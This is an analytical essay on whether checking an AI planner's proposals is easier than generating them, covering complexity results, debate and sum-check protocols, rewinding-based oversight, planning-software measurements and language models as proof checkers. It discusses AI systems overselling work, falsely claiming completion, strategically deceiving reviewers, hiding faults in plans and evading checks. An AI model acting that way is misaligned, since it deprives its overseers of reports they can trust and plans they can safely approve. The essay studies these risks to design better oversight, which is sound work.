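All this assumes that the planner has validated its plan. A language model can write a 20-step plan in a few seconds by imitating plans that worked elsewhere, without running any of the steps. Checking such a plan then takes far longer than writing it. If one in ten of these plans is valid and each of the others fails from only one initial state, the reviewer's computer needs about 70 days on average to find the first valid one.

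Wei lists other tasks where verifying takes longer than proposing. It can take longer to check the facts in an essay than to write it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. In both cases the proposer may not know whether the claim is true. Someone who knew that the diet worked would have good evidence, such as a trial, and a careful essayist could hand over the sources. So these examples don't contradict the argument about a planner who knows, but they show how much easier it is to propose something without knowing whether it's true.

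There is reason to expect such proposals. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on tasks that are larger, harder or difficult to check with a program. This is one researcher's impression from using the systems, not a measurement, but it fits Wei's "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If Wei is right, planners will tend to get the least reliable training on the plans that are hardest to review.

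The reviewer can respond by requiring the planner to prove its claim. If the planner hasn't counted the failures and submits a false count, the sum-check protocol will almost certainly reject it, and the reviewer will lose only a few seconds. The work of validation then falls on the planner, which probably has more computing power. Honest planners must do this work too, so the reviewer will receive fewer plans and wait longer for them. If the planner can't do the work either, the reviewer must again choose between checking the plan incompletely and refusing it.

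### Better than doing it oneself, or safe to carry out

Christiano and Wentworth disagree about whether people can safely delegate difficult work to AI systems, and their disagreement involves both relative and absolute claims. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. He supported this only by appealing to practical experience.

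In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano believes the stronger claim that verification is generally easy. Wentworth thinks it usually isn't. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would find it was worse than it should be in ways he had never noticed. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

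A commenter replied that this is an objection to a different claim. Hidden flaws in a keyboard count against "verification is easier than generation" only if making a better keyboard would be easier than noticing the flaws. That is correct, and the relative claim is often enough for a buyer. Someone who needs a keyboard has to buy or make one, and a flawed keyboard from a shop is probably better than anything they could build.

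A reviewer can also refuse the plan and do nothing, so they need to know whether carrying it out is better than leaving things as they are. Knowing that their own plan would have been worse doesn't settle this. In the same discussion, Wentworth argues that a single property can block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't easily verify it. One of his examples is whether an AI system is strategically deceiving them. Another commenter pointed out that strategic deception takes many forms, some of which people can test for. Such tests provide evidence, but when one undetected fault could cause a disaster, the reviewer still needs to know that carrying out the plan is better than doing nothing.

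The two men had argued about this in 2022, in the comments on Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth said that evaluation isn't easier than generation when the main problem is proposals that look good but aren't. Only a small fraction of the documents that look like good proposals are good. Another participant gave the example of 2²⁰⁰ promising proposals, of which 2¹⁰⁰ are correct, so one picked at random would almost certainly be wrong.

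Christiano answered that the same count applies to people's proposals, and it isn't true that nearly all of those are bad. He thought that better evaluation by reviewers makes a difference even before it is almost perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement. He also argued that people can trust the process behind their own proposals as well as the result, and that an AI system could more easily fake a line of reasoning that people can follow.

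For plans, the answer depends on how many starting states an invalid plan fails from. If each invalid plan fails from only one of 2⁴⁰ states, Wentworth is nearly right, because checking even half of the states helps little. If invalid plans fail from 1% of the states, Christiano is right, and a day's work by hand makes a large difference. A planner that gains from approval can move its plans towards the first case by removing the common failures and keeping the rare ones.

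In the same discussion, Leike separated a strong and a weak version of his principle. In the strong version, people can avoid accepting any bad proposal. They may reject some good ones, which is acceptable because more computing power can supply others. Such a check would be sound, but Leike thought this version was unlikely to be true. In the weak version, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was optimistic about this version, but it is again a relative claim and leaves open whether the assisted reviewer is good enough for a particular plan.

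### What remains for the person

In the 13-day check, a computer does all 1.1 trillion runs. If the reviewer only signs the result, the same plans go ahead as would without the reviewer. A person can still make a difference before the check begins and when it finds a counterexample.

Reviewers have to decide which goal the plan must meet and what the model includes. Adding a 41st unknown fact, such as whether a door is locked, doubles the checking time to 25 days, so they also have to judge which facts are worth the extra time. Making these decisions can be harder than the original job. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says that when he outsources a piece of software, stating what he wants in a formal verification language takes at least as much work as writing the code.

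The checker also can't choose the threshold. Suppose one reviewer requires a success probability of 95% and another requires 99%. A plan that succeeds 97% of the time is acceptable only to the first, so a program that sees the plan but not the threshold can't give both the right answer. More generally, Majumdar (2026) proves in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that no fixed verifier is always right when correctness depends on the evaluator in a way that no further information about the task can settle. Majumdar recommends leaving that part of a task to a person. Once the reviewer has written down a threshold, a program can apply it.

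Such preparation can make later checks much easier. Wei notes that an answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition problem, and that good test cases make it quick to check a program. But somebody has to produce the key or test cases first. A participant in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* made this point about AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that researchers had spent learning to recognise a good encryption system. Despite that effort, nobody has proved that AES is secure.

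When the checker finds a counterexample, the person can replay 20 steps in about a minute. A program could confirm that the plan fails in the model, but the person can also ask whether the counterexample's initial state could really occur and whether the outcome is bad. If either answer is no, the model or the goal needs correcting rather than the plan.

How much the planner may say to the reviewer also matters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) discusses experiments in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and a judge decided whether to believe it. Judges were less accurate than when two advisers debated, and many human judges made mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. The paper's protocol therefore ignores how persuasive the model is. An efficient algorithm checks the claims and asks the person for a few judgments,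 and a claim is acceptable only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

If the checker reports no counterexample, the person has to decide whether to trust that result. They can test the checker on faulty plans whose counterexamples they already know. If it finds the fault in every one of 300 such plans, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. The planner's faults may be of another kind, however, especially if the planner has studied the checker. A better safeguard is to have the checker produce a proof that a second, much simpler program can verify, because a person can read a program of a few hundred lines.

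## Counterexamples from a critic weaker than the planner

A reviewer can confirm a counterexample with one run of the plan, without trusting whoever found it. The reviewer can therefore leave the search for faults to a critic they have no reason to trust. For conformant plans, this critic can also be a weaker program than the planner.

### One plan, one state, one replay

The planner submits a plan, the critic names a possible initial state, and the reviewer runs the plan once from that state. Checking a 20-step plan this way takes a person about a minute, however many other initial states there are.

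The planner has to find a plan that works from every initial state, which is a Σ2P problem. The critic already has the plan and only has to find one initial state where it fails, which is an NP search. The reviewer then checks that the plan fails from that state, which is in P. The gap in difficulty between finding a plan and checking it didn't help much when a reviewer had to validate large plans alone, but here it allows the critic to be weaker than the planner. A program that could solve every NP search instantly could find a fault in any invalid conformant plan, however capable the planner that produced it. But unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, the same program couldn't find valid plans for every problem in polynomial time.

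The critic's search may still be intractable. Researchers often measure its worst case against the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for 3-SAT takes exponential time on some formulas. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses have at most three terms. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation, with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in more than polynomial but less than exponential time. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic has also announced a refutation, and that three researchers central to the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review.

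Even if the result is correct, it may not help with a plan of ordinary size. For 20 steps and 40 unknown facts, the critic's formula has at least 840 variables, one for each fact at each of 21 points in time. An algorithm whose running time depends on all 840 could be slower than checking the plan from each of the 2⁴⁰ possible initial states.

### When a critic's silence counts

This kind of review needs only one critic that can find the fault and will report it, even if all the others side with the planner. The reviewer also has to be able to follow one run and tell whether it failed.

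A dishonest critic can waste the reviewer's time by claiming that the plan fails from states where it works. A person who spent a minute on each claim would need about 17 hours to dismiss a thousand of them, but a computer could run the plan from all of those states in a fraction of a second.

If the critics report nothing, the plan may be valid, or they may have missed a fault or kept quiet about one. Their silence proves validity only if at least one of them searched every possibility and reported truthfully. A complete search can produce a proof that a simple program can check, but if NP and coNP differ, some of these proofs will be too long to check.

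When critics have different weaknesses, adding more of them makes their failure to find a fault stronger evidence that the plan is valid. Suppose each critic finds the fault in 30% of invalid plans. Ten critics whose successes are independent would together find it in 97% of them. Ten copies of one program that miss the same faults would still find it in only 30%.

Sometimes the evidence of a fault is itself hard to follow. Leike said in his talk that if only a complicated test case can demonstrate a bug, the person would need another assistant to look for mistakes in the test case. He sorts tasks into levels. People can evaluate level-one tasks alone, and level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. Level-three tasks need a level-two assistant, and so on.

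Leike considers knowing which level a task is on a core open problem, because an assistant might understand this better than its supervisors and exploit the difference. The problem doesn't arise for conformant plans as long as a program or person can judge a single run, because every invalid plan has a counterexample that one run can confirm.

### Plans that may sometimes fail

One failed run doesn't refute a plan that only has to succeed 95% of the time, and neither do a thousand failed runs if the critic chose them. If the plan's outcome depends on 60 coin tosses, the critic would have to list about 6 × 10¹⁶ failing cases to show that the plan succeeds less than 95% of the time.

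When a margin of error is acceptable, the reviewer can simulate random runs without a critic. For an exact answer, the reviewer can query the planner using the sum-check protocol or set up a debate between two programs about the count.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through such arguments. Two programs take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the programs dispute how many prime numbers lie in a range. One program states the count for each half of the range, the other marks one half as wrong, and they repeat this on that half until a single number is left for the judge to test.

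The same method works for counting a plan's successes. Take the sand castle plan "dig, dig, erect" and let four fair coins determine the outcome. The first two coins decide the two digs, and heads on either produces a moat. With a moat, the castle stands if the third coin lands heads. Without one, the fourth must land heads too. The plan succeeds in 7 of the 16 equally likely cases, but a dishonest planner claims 9, which would be more than half.

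1. The planner has to divide its 9 successes by the first coin. It claims 4 for heads and 5 for tails. The true numbers are 4 and 3, so the critic points to tails.
2. The planner divides the 5 by the second coin, claiming 2 for heads and 3 for tails. The true numbers are 2 and 1, and the critic points to tails again.
3. The planner divides the 3 by the third coin, claiming 2 for heads and 1 for tails. The true numbers are 1 and 0. Both claims are false, and the critic picks tails.
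4. The planner divides the 1 by the fourth coin, claiming 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The critic points to heads.

The reviewer now runs the plan with the coin flips tails, tails, tails and heads. Both digs fail, and so does the attempt to build without a moat. The planner claimed a success for these flips, so the reviewer rejects its count.

If a total is false and the two parts add up to it, at least one part is also false, so there is always a false part for the critic to point to. If the total is true, an honest planner can give true numbers every time, and the final run will confirm them. For 60 coin tosses, the reviewer does 60 additions and runs the plan once.

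The sum-check protocol needs no critic, but it requires a formula that the reviewer can evaluate at numbers other than 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the reviewer had to evaluate a plan with one fact set to 7 and another to 4. A person judging whether a run succeeded can't make sense of such values. A debate ends with an ordinary run, which a person can judge. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that the main theorem about debate still holds when some answers come from a source nobody can look inside, such as human judgment, while the corresponding theorem about questioning a single prover does not.

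The critic's task is harder here than with conformant plans. To know which half is false, it must be able to count successes, which is as hard as evaluating the plan exactly. Its task is still in a lower class than finding a plan, if PP and NP^PP differ.

The planner could instead describe one typical run and defend it step by step, which might seem simpler. But Irving and colleagues warn that a dishonest program could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. They leave open how to design a natural debate about a typical outcome.

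### Claims that no better plan exists

Irving and colleagues show that each move in a debate can add another "there is" or "for all" to the question. With one move, a program proposes an answer and the judge checks it, so debate covers the questions in NP. With two moves, a second program tries to refute the answer before the judge decides, and debate covers Σ2P. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE.

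Their proof uses the fact that every PSPACE question can be written in the form "there is *y*₁, for all *y*₂, there is *y*₃, and so on", followed by a test that runs in polynomial time. One program chooses the "there is" values and the other chooses the "for all" values. The judge then runs the test once on those values. If both programs play perfectly, the first wins exactly when the answer is yes. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who learns which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play and counting the score.

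PSPACE contains NP^PP, so two programs can also debate whether any plan meets a threshold.

| The planner claims | The critic responds with | How the debate continues | The critic's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| This plan works in every case | An initial state | The reviewer runs the plan once | NP search |
| No plan works in every case | A plan | The planner names a state where it fails, and the reviewer runs it once | Σ2P search |
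| This plan exceeds the threshold | The half with a false count, in each round | The reviewer runs the last remaining case | Exact counting |
| No plan exceeds the threshold | A plan and its number of successes | The planner challenges the count, half by half | NP^PP search |

Suppose the planner claims that no three-step plan for the sand castle succeeds in more than 37 of 64 cases. The critic could name "dig, erect, erect" and claim 38 successes. The true count is 36, so the planner would challenge the claim, and the debate would end with a single run that the critic had wrongly called a success.

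Whether the dispute is about one plan or all possible plans, the judge's work consists of some additions and one run, so the gap between validation and generation no longer matters to the judge. It still matters to the critic, who has to find a suitable plan to refute the claim that none exists. A critic weaker than the planner may not be able to find one.

These results assume perfect play. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where it holds. They also warn that during training, both programs might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they have no lies left to practise on. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

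### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) shows that the judge doesn't even have to carry out the final test. One program writes out the whole calculation with all its intermediate values, the other points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step.

If the calculation consists of *s* elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read about log₂ *s* + 3 bits. The log₂ *s* bits identify the disputed operation, and the other three give its two inputs and its result. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits. A reviewer who couldn't follow a whole run could therefore still judge the dispute by checking one step.

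Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that, for every question an efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They put this at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however hard the question. That is roughly the minimum for any question that depends on every bit of the input. Their general method can need more, because the judge's test may be longer than the input. If the test takes a trillion operations, the judge still reads at most 43 bits.

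The result holds when both programs have unlimited computing power, one of them is honest, and the judge follows a fixed rule that everyone knows. The paper leaves open whether it also holds for programs with limited computing power, for judges whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and for debates between actual language models. Counting bits also leaves out the time a person needs to understand the question and what the disputed step means.

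Chen and colleagues object that the two programs in a debate may not be equally capable, and that possibly neither is truthful. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) does without a truthful program by relying on people's ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later. The prover, the model that has to prove its result, first completes its record of the calculation. The reviewer asks about one entry, restores the prover to the moment when it completed the record, and asks about another. Since the prover can't remember the first question, it can't take that question into account when it answers the second.

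Like the protocols of Chen and colleagues, their method works only for robust computations, so it doesn't cover conformant validation. In a robust computation, a false result requires many false judgments, so random checks are likely to find one. If more than 30% of the judgments would have to be false, the chance that 80 random checks all miss them is less than one in two trillion.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The computation took a majority vote over 256 to 67 million such guesses. The reviewer's program had to check a median of only 74 to 80 of them, whatever the total. For the larger votes, the prover took about 60 times as long as computing the result directly.

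The paper calls the test a proof of concept and lists several limits. The test used only images for which the computation was robust, and it didn't count the overhead of saving and restoring the model. For a simple majority vote, the reviewer could get the answer without a prover by sampling about as many guesses. The guarantee also fails if a cheating model can store information somewhere that the reviewer doesn't restore.

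### A planner that hides faults

The third premise of the argument for review is that checking is also easier for the plans a planner actually submits. Counterexamples from a critic weaker than the planner support this premise if the planner is trying to find valid plans and sometimes makes mistakes. A dishonest planner only needs a plan that looks valid, and it can choose the fault first and build the plan around it.

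The relevant comparison is then between how hard it is to hide a fault and how hard it is to find it. The hierarchy results don't show that the reviewer has the advantage, because they concern the difficulty of finding valid plans. Making an invalid plan whose fault is hard to find could still be easy.

Hiding something can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can set a six-digit code in seconds, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations. Modern encryption relies on mathematical problems like this, which are quick to set but seem to take far too long to solve. Nobody has proved that such problems exist, and assuming they do is stronger than assuming that P differs from NP. If they do exist, a planner with modest computing power could submit plans with faults that even much more powerful critics would almost certainly miss.

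Using a copy of the planner as the critic doesn't solve this. Leike suggested that, in tests of AI assistance, a model could introduce flaws and then be trained to help find them, because it would have information about the kinds of flaws it tends to produce. That could narrow the search considerably, but even a copy with information about how the planner hides faults would lack the code the planner picked at random.

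Debates have a related weakness, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest program makes a flawed argument, but its opponent can't find the flaw. In the debate about 60 coin tosses, suppose the planner overstates the number of successes by one and puts the error in one half each time the cases are split. The critic may suspect that the total is wrong without knowing which half to challenge. If it can count 2⁴⁰ cases directly, it first has to guess correctly 20 times in a row, and the chance of that is about one in a million.

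A large overstatement is easier to catch. If the planner claims a 95% success rate for a plan that succeeds only 80% of the time, the critic can split the cases in half and estimate the success rate in each half by sampling. The claimed rate for at least one half must be overstated by at least as much as the overall rate, so the critic can keep splitting the overstated half until few enough cases remain to count. Critics with limited computing power are therefore most useful when faults are common or the planner overstates the success rate by a lot. A sound check protects better against a single hidden failure because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the fault.

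### Whether people recognise a fault once they see it

A critic that finds the fault still has to convince the reviewer. In their exchange about halting programs, Christiano told Wentworth that this is usually the easy part. He wrote that it can be extremely hard to tell whether software has a security flaw, but quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. Someone hiding a flaw can concentrate on one place while the defender has to search everywhere, but that advantage disappears once someone points to the place. Christiano asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to recognise even after they are pointed out.

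Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, and that even a real one would be hard to verify if someone presented it. Rarely seeing these cases is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare. As indirect evidence that they exist, he mentioned jury trials, which he considers very unreliable. One lawyer can point out a real problem in the other's case, and the jurors may still be unable to confirm it.

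Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees. People can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, or 10 hours, or 100, and for flaws that only an expert can confirm. They can also use cases where the truth eventually comes out, for instance when someone exploits the flaw to break into the system. He had looked at some entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

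For conformant plans, Christiano is right as long as a program can tell whether a run succeeded. The reviewer doesn't have to understand how the critic found the initial state or why the plan fails there. His case is weaker for plans with a required success probability, because when a plan falls just short of the threshold, there may be no short written proof of this. But such a plan is almost as good as one that passes, so this matters less than a serious flaw that nobody can confirm.

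Wentworth's objection is most serious when a person has to judge whether the outcome is acceptable. Suppose a critic correctly warns that a plan would cause harm, but the reviewer doesn't understand why and dismisses the warning. The reviewer would then record a false alarm, and a thousand such mistakes would make the critic look unreliable. To find out how often this happens, researchers need test cases where they already know which warnings are correct.

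## What measurements show about checking and finding

Complexity results describe the hardest plans to check, so researchers have to measure how much work ordinary plans take. The closest measurements come from planning software that performs the same coNP-complete check a reviewer would need. Studies of language models are further from plans under uncertainty, but they show what happens when the checker makes mistakes, and one gives an idea of how long people take to check.

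### A planner with its own critic

CPCES, which Grastien and Scala, in *CPCES*, presented in 2020, contains both a plan generator and a checker. It keeps a small sample of possible initial states and repeats three steps:

1. An ordinary classical planner finds a plan that works from every state in the sample.
2. A SAT solver looks for a possible initial state from which this plan fails.
3. If the solver finds one, CPCES adds it to the sample and returns to step 1. If there is none, the plan is valid.

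If no single plan works for every initial state in the sample, none can work for the whole problem, and CPCES reports that the problem is unsolvable. Grastien and Scala point out that the sample then shows why. A reviewer can examine its few initial states, although confirming that no single plan handles them all is itself a planning problem.

Zhang and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on choosing counterexamples, describe a robot that must put three items in a bin. Each item is in one of four places, so there are 64 initial states. In a good run, each counterexample puts every item somewhere new, and after four of them the plan visits all four places and looks for all three items in each. In a bad run, each new counterexample tests only one item in one new place, and the planner, CPCES, needs ten. With 20 places, there would be 8,000 initial states, and the good and bad runs would take 20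 and 58 counterexamples. A critic can therefore help the planner a great deal by choosing counterexamples well, but even poor choices leave most initial states unexamined.

The loop also works when actions have uncertain effects. In *Non-Deterministic Conformant Planning Using a Counterexample-Guided Incremental Compilation to Classical Planning*, Scala and Grastien again use a classical planner to propose plans and a SAT solver to check them.

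### Ten quadrillion initial states

Fang and colleagues built a planner called iGC that repairs plans instead of replacing them. It starts with a plan for a single initial state. When the SAT solver finds a state from which the plan fails, iGC inserts actions so that the plan works from that state too. It then removes any stretch of actions that makes no difference to the states it has collected.

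iGC solved 989 of 1,179 problems from 50 domains, or families of similar problems, with a limit of one hour per problem. The next best planner, DNF, solved 784, and two versions of CPCES, iCPCES and gCPCES, solved 481 and 473.

One of these problems has about 10¹⁶ initial states. Running a plan from every one of them, at a million per second, would take more than 300 years. iGC found a plan of 1,009 actions in 24 seconds, using only 84 initial states. It made about one check per state, so the average check took less than 0.3 seconds.

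The number of initial states is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. iGC needed 0.14 seconds and four states to solve a problem with 20.7 million initial states, but 210 seconds and 144 states to solve one with 3 million. The earlier estimate of 13 days to check a plan with 40 unknown facts was based on running the plan from every initial state. A SAT solver can check a plan much faster when the problem has as much structure as these do.

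iGC's results are weaker when the initial state is very uncertain. It solved 56 of the 101 problems that Fang and colleagues put in this group, while two older planners, CNF and PIP, solved 84 and 78. Part of the gap comes from one domain of 16 problems, where iGC solved none because its classical planner couldn't supply a plan that iGC could repair. Without that domain, iGC still trails, with 56 of 85 solved against 68 for CNF and 67 for PIP.

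Researchers use such problems to compare planners, not to find the plans that are hardest to check. The solving times also leave out problems that a planner failed to solve. These measurements show only that the check is often fast.

### Where the time goes

Fang and colleagues also recorded how much of each planner's time went into checking. For eight domains, the table gives the average seconds spent on checking, the average total seconds, and the share of the total spent on checking. The averages cover only problems that all the compared planners solved.

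| Domain | iCPCES | gCPCES | iGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| cube-center | 4.0 of 302.9 (1%) | 4.6 of 144.4 (3%) | 0.3 of 0.4 (76%) |
| uts-r | 7.5 of 358.5 (2%) | 2.7 of 23.1 (12%) | 1.2 of 1.5 (79%) |
| new-push | 1.3 of 8.4 (16%) | 0.7 of 4.9 (14%) | 11.3 of 15.4 (74%) |
| reward | 62.9 of 175.6 (36%) | 98.9 of 626.6 (16%) | 2.8 of 3.2 (85%) |
| retrieve | 41.1 of 44.5 (92%) | 70.3 of 457.9 (15%) | 1.5 of 1.8 (85%) |
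| dispose | 33.6 of 35.8 (94%) | 19.5 of 257.4 (8%) | 1.8 of 2.1 (84%) |
| or-dispose | 41.3 of 43.3 (95%) | 11.2 of 116.2 (10%) | 1.6 of 6.1 (27%) |
| safe | 5.1 of 7.4 (69%) | 1.2 of 2.1 (60%) | 4.2 of 4.5 (94%) |

Whether checking or searching takes longer depends on the planner as much as on the problem. In the dispose domain, checking takes 94% of the time in one version of CPCES and 8% in the other. gCPCES spends most of its time searching in every row except the last. This fits the three improvements in *Improvements to CPCES* (Zhang and Grastien, 2023), two of which speed up the search for a plan, while the third reduces the number of searches. iGC searches so quickly that checking often takes longer. In ten of the 15 domains where it took more than a second on average, it spent over half of the time checking.

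These shares overstate what a reviewer would have to do, because the planner checks a plan in every round, while a reviewer checks only the finished plan, once. In the or-dispose domain, iGC averaged 118.5 rounds, so a single check took about 0.014 seconds, or 1/440 of the total time. iCPCES took about 42 rounds at roughly one second per check, or 1/44 of its total. But the last check may take longer than the earlier ones, because the solver has to rule out every possible counterexample instead of stopping at the first one it finds.

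A planner can also make its plans easier to check by leaving out needless steps. When Fang and colleagues had their planner remove redundant actions, the average plan in a domain called sqr-center shrank from 945 actions to 183, and total checking time fell from 142 seconds to 28. In the blocks domain, however, checking time rose from 6 seconds to 34 even though plans shrank from 328 actions to 213. Fang and colleagues attribute most such setbacks to the solver returning different counterexamples, which change how the planner's search proceeds.

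In all these experiments, the generator and the checker are parts of one program with a single aim. The generator uses each counterexample to improve its plan and does nothing to hide the remaining faults. The times therefore show how long it takes to review a cooperative planner's work, but not how long a SAT solver would need if a planner had built the plan around a hidden fault.

### Adding up the failures

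*A Counter-Example Based Approach to Probabilistic Conformant Planning* (Zhang, Grastien and Gretton, 2024) extends the loop to plans with a required success probability and proves the method sound and complete. The checker collects groups of failing states until their total probability is too high for the plan to meet that requirement.

Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Counter-Example Based Planning Under Uncertainty* (2025), gives the example of a robot that has to reach the centre of a 3 by 3 grid. The robot starts in column 1 with probability 0.2, column 2 with probability 0.7 and column 3 with probability 0.1, and the rows have the same probabilities. If a plan must succeed with probability at least 0.75, a checker can reject the plan of doing nothing without looking at the rows. That plan fails whenever the robot starts in column 1 or column 3, which happens with probability 0.3, more than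 the permitted 0.25.

This refutation is short enough for a person to follow because column 1 is a group of states in which the plan always fails, whatever row the robot is in. If failures are scattered over many small groups, the list gets long.

The probabilities can't simply be added, because groups can overlap. Column 1 and row 1 each have probability 0.2, but the chance that the robot starts in at least one of them is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.36. The program therefore translates its description of the failing states into a form called d-DNNF, which lets it compute the total in a single pass of multiplications and additions. The translation is now the hard part, and if a program could always do it quickly, PP would equal P.

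Zhang tested several versions of the planner on seven domains with thresholds of 0.99, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5, allowing 30 minutes per problem. Lowering the threshold can slow the planner down, even though more plans are then acceptable. One version solved a dispose problem in 9.5 seconds at 0.99, took 369 seconds at 0.9, and ran out of time at 0.75 and 0.5.

Evidence against a plan becomes harder to collect and use as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 0.99, a plan is refuted once its known failures exceed 1% of cases, and a single group of cases is often enough, whereas at 0.5 the failures must exceed half of all cases. The next plan must succeed in at least one group from each earlier plan's list of failures, and longer lists give the planner more combinations to consider.

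This pattern doesn't hold for all probabilistic planners. An older planner, Probabilistic-FF, took 381 seconds on one family of problems at 0.99 and 0.14 seconds at 0.5. It was also generally faster than the new method on problems that took less than ten seconds, but the new method did better on harder ones.

Whether checking or searching takes longer depends on the problem. Checking was the slow step in a problem with 100 bombs, because the program had to test up to 100 groups for each plan, but in a large dispose problem the slow step was searching for the next plan. Zhang responded with a version that runs several searches and checks in parallel.

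These programs evaluate plans exactly, and only the initial state is uncertain. A reviewer who can accept a small error can simulate the plan instead. The exact method is more useful when the margin of error has to be very small, if the failures fall into a manageable number of groups.

### Language models as proof checkers

A SAT solver doesn't accept an invalid plan unless the solver has a bug, whereas a language model can misjudge any plan. But when the goal is hard to write down formally, a reviewer may have no better assistant than a language model.

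Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested how well models find mistakes in mathematical proofs. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. After filtering, they kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Mathematicians judged every step, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, and found 780 wrong steps (42%).

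The researchers then asked 29 models to do the same job. The table shows balanced accuracy for six of them, which is the average of a checker's success rates on correct items and on incorrect items. Random guessing would score 50% on judging steps and whole answers. An answer counts as correct only if all of its steps are correct.

| Checker | Single steps | Whole answers | Naming the first error |
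|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 57.0% | 49.4% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current checkers may well do better. Pandit and colleagues report that the weaker models mark nearly every step as correct. They also report the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which together with the first summary score implies that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who used it as a critic could conclude almost nothing when it flagged no errors.

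Pandit and colleagues also ask how hard verifying is compared with generating. The rate at which a model judges its own answers correctly isn't directly comparable with the rate at which it solves the problems, so a higher judging rate wouldn't by itself show that checking is easier than finding. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 got only 4 of its 72 answers entirely right, so a checker that rejected all 72 without reading them would have judged 94% of them correctly.

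Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, since always saying "no" scores 50%, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted answers are wrong. When most proposals are bad, many of the accepted ones can be wrong unless the checker is very reliable. When checking whole answers, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 98% of the correct ones and rejected about 59% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for its own 72 answers, it would accept all 4 correct answers and about 28 wrong ones. GPT-5 is a much better checker, but at its average rates it would still accept between 4 and 10 wrong answers along with 3 or 4 correct ones.

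A proof also differs from a plan in ways that affect how hard it is to check. Each step of a proof is supposed to follow from earlier ones, so a complete proof is already the kind of evidence a reviewer would want. A conformant plan is usually just a list of actions, without that evidence. But a program can check a formal plan, whereas these proofs are written in ordinary mathematical language and take judgment to assess. The scores are therefore most relevant to plans whose outcomes someone has to interpret.

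### More proposals, more judges and better generators

Since checkers make mistakes, a planner that submits many proposals may eventually get a bad one through. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studies this with published results from 26 models on seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and programming. Suppose a share *p* of proposals is correct, and a checker accepts correct proposals with probability *τ* and wrong ones with probability *f*. The share of accepted proposals that are correct is then

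*τp* / (*τp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 10% of plans are valid and the checker accepts every valid plan and 5% of the invalid ones, 69% of accepted plans are valid. If only 1% of plans are valid, that share falls to 17%. When a system picks at random among accepted plans, generating more plans makes it more likely that at least one is accepted, but can't raise the chance that the chosen plan is valid above that share.

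In one example, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered each problem in a mathematics set many times. At least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%. Choosing the most common answer therefore missed many correct answers that the model had found.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, because judges tend to miss the same errors. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If each judge were fooled half the time, independently of the others, only 14% of wrong answers would fool six or more.

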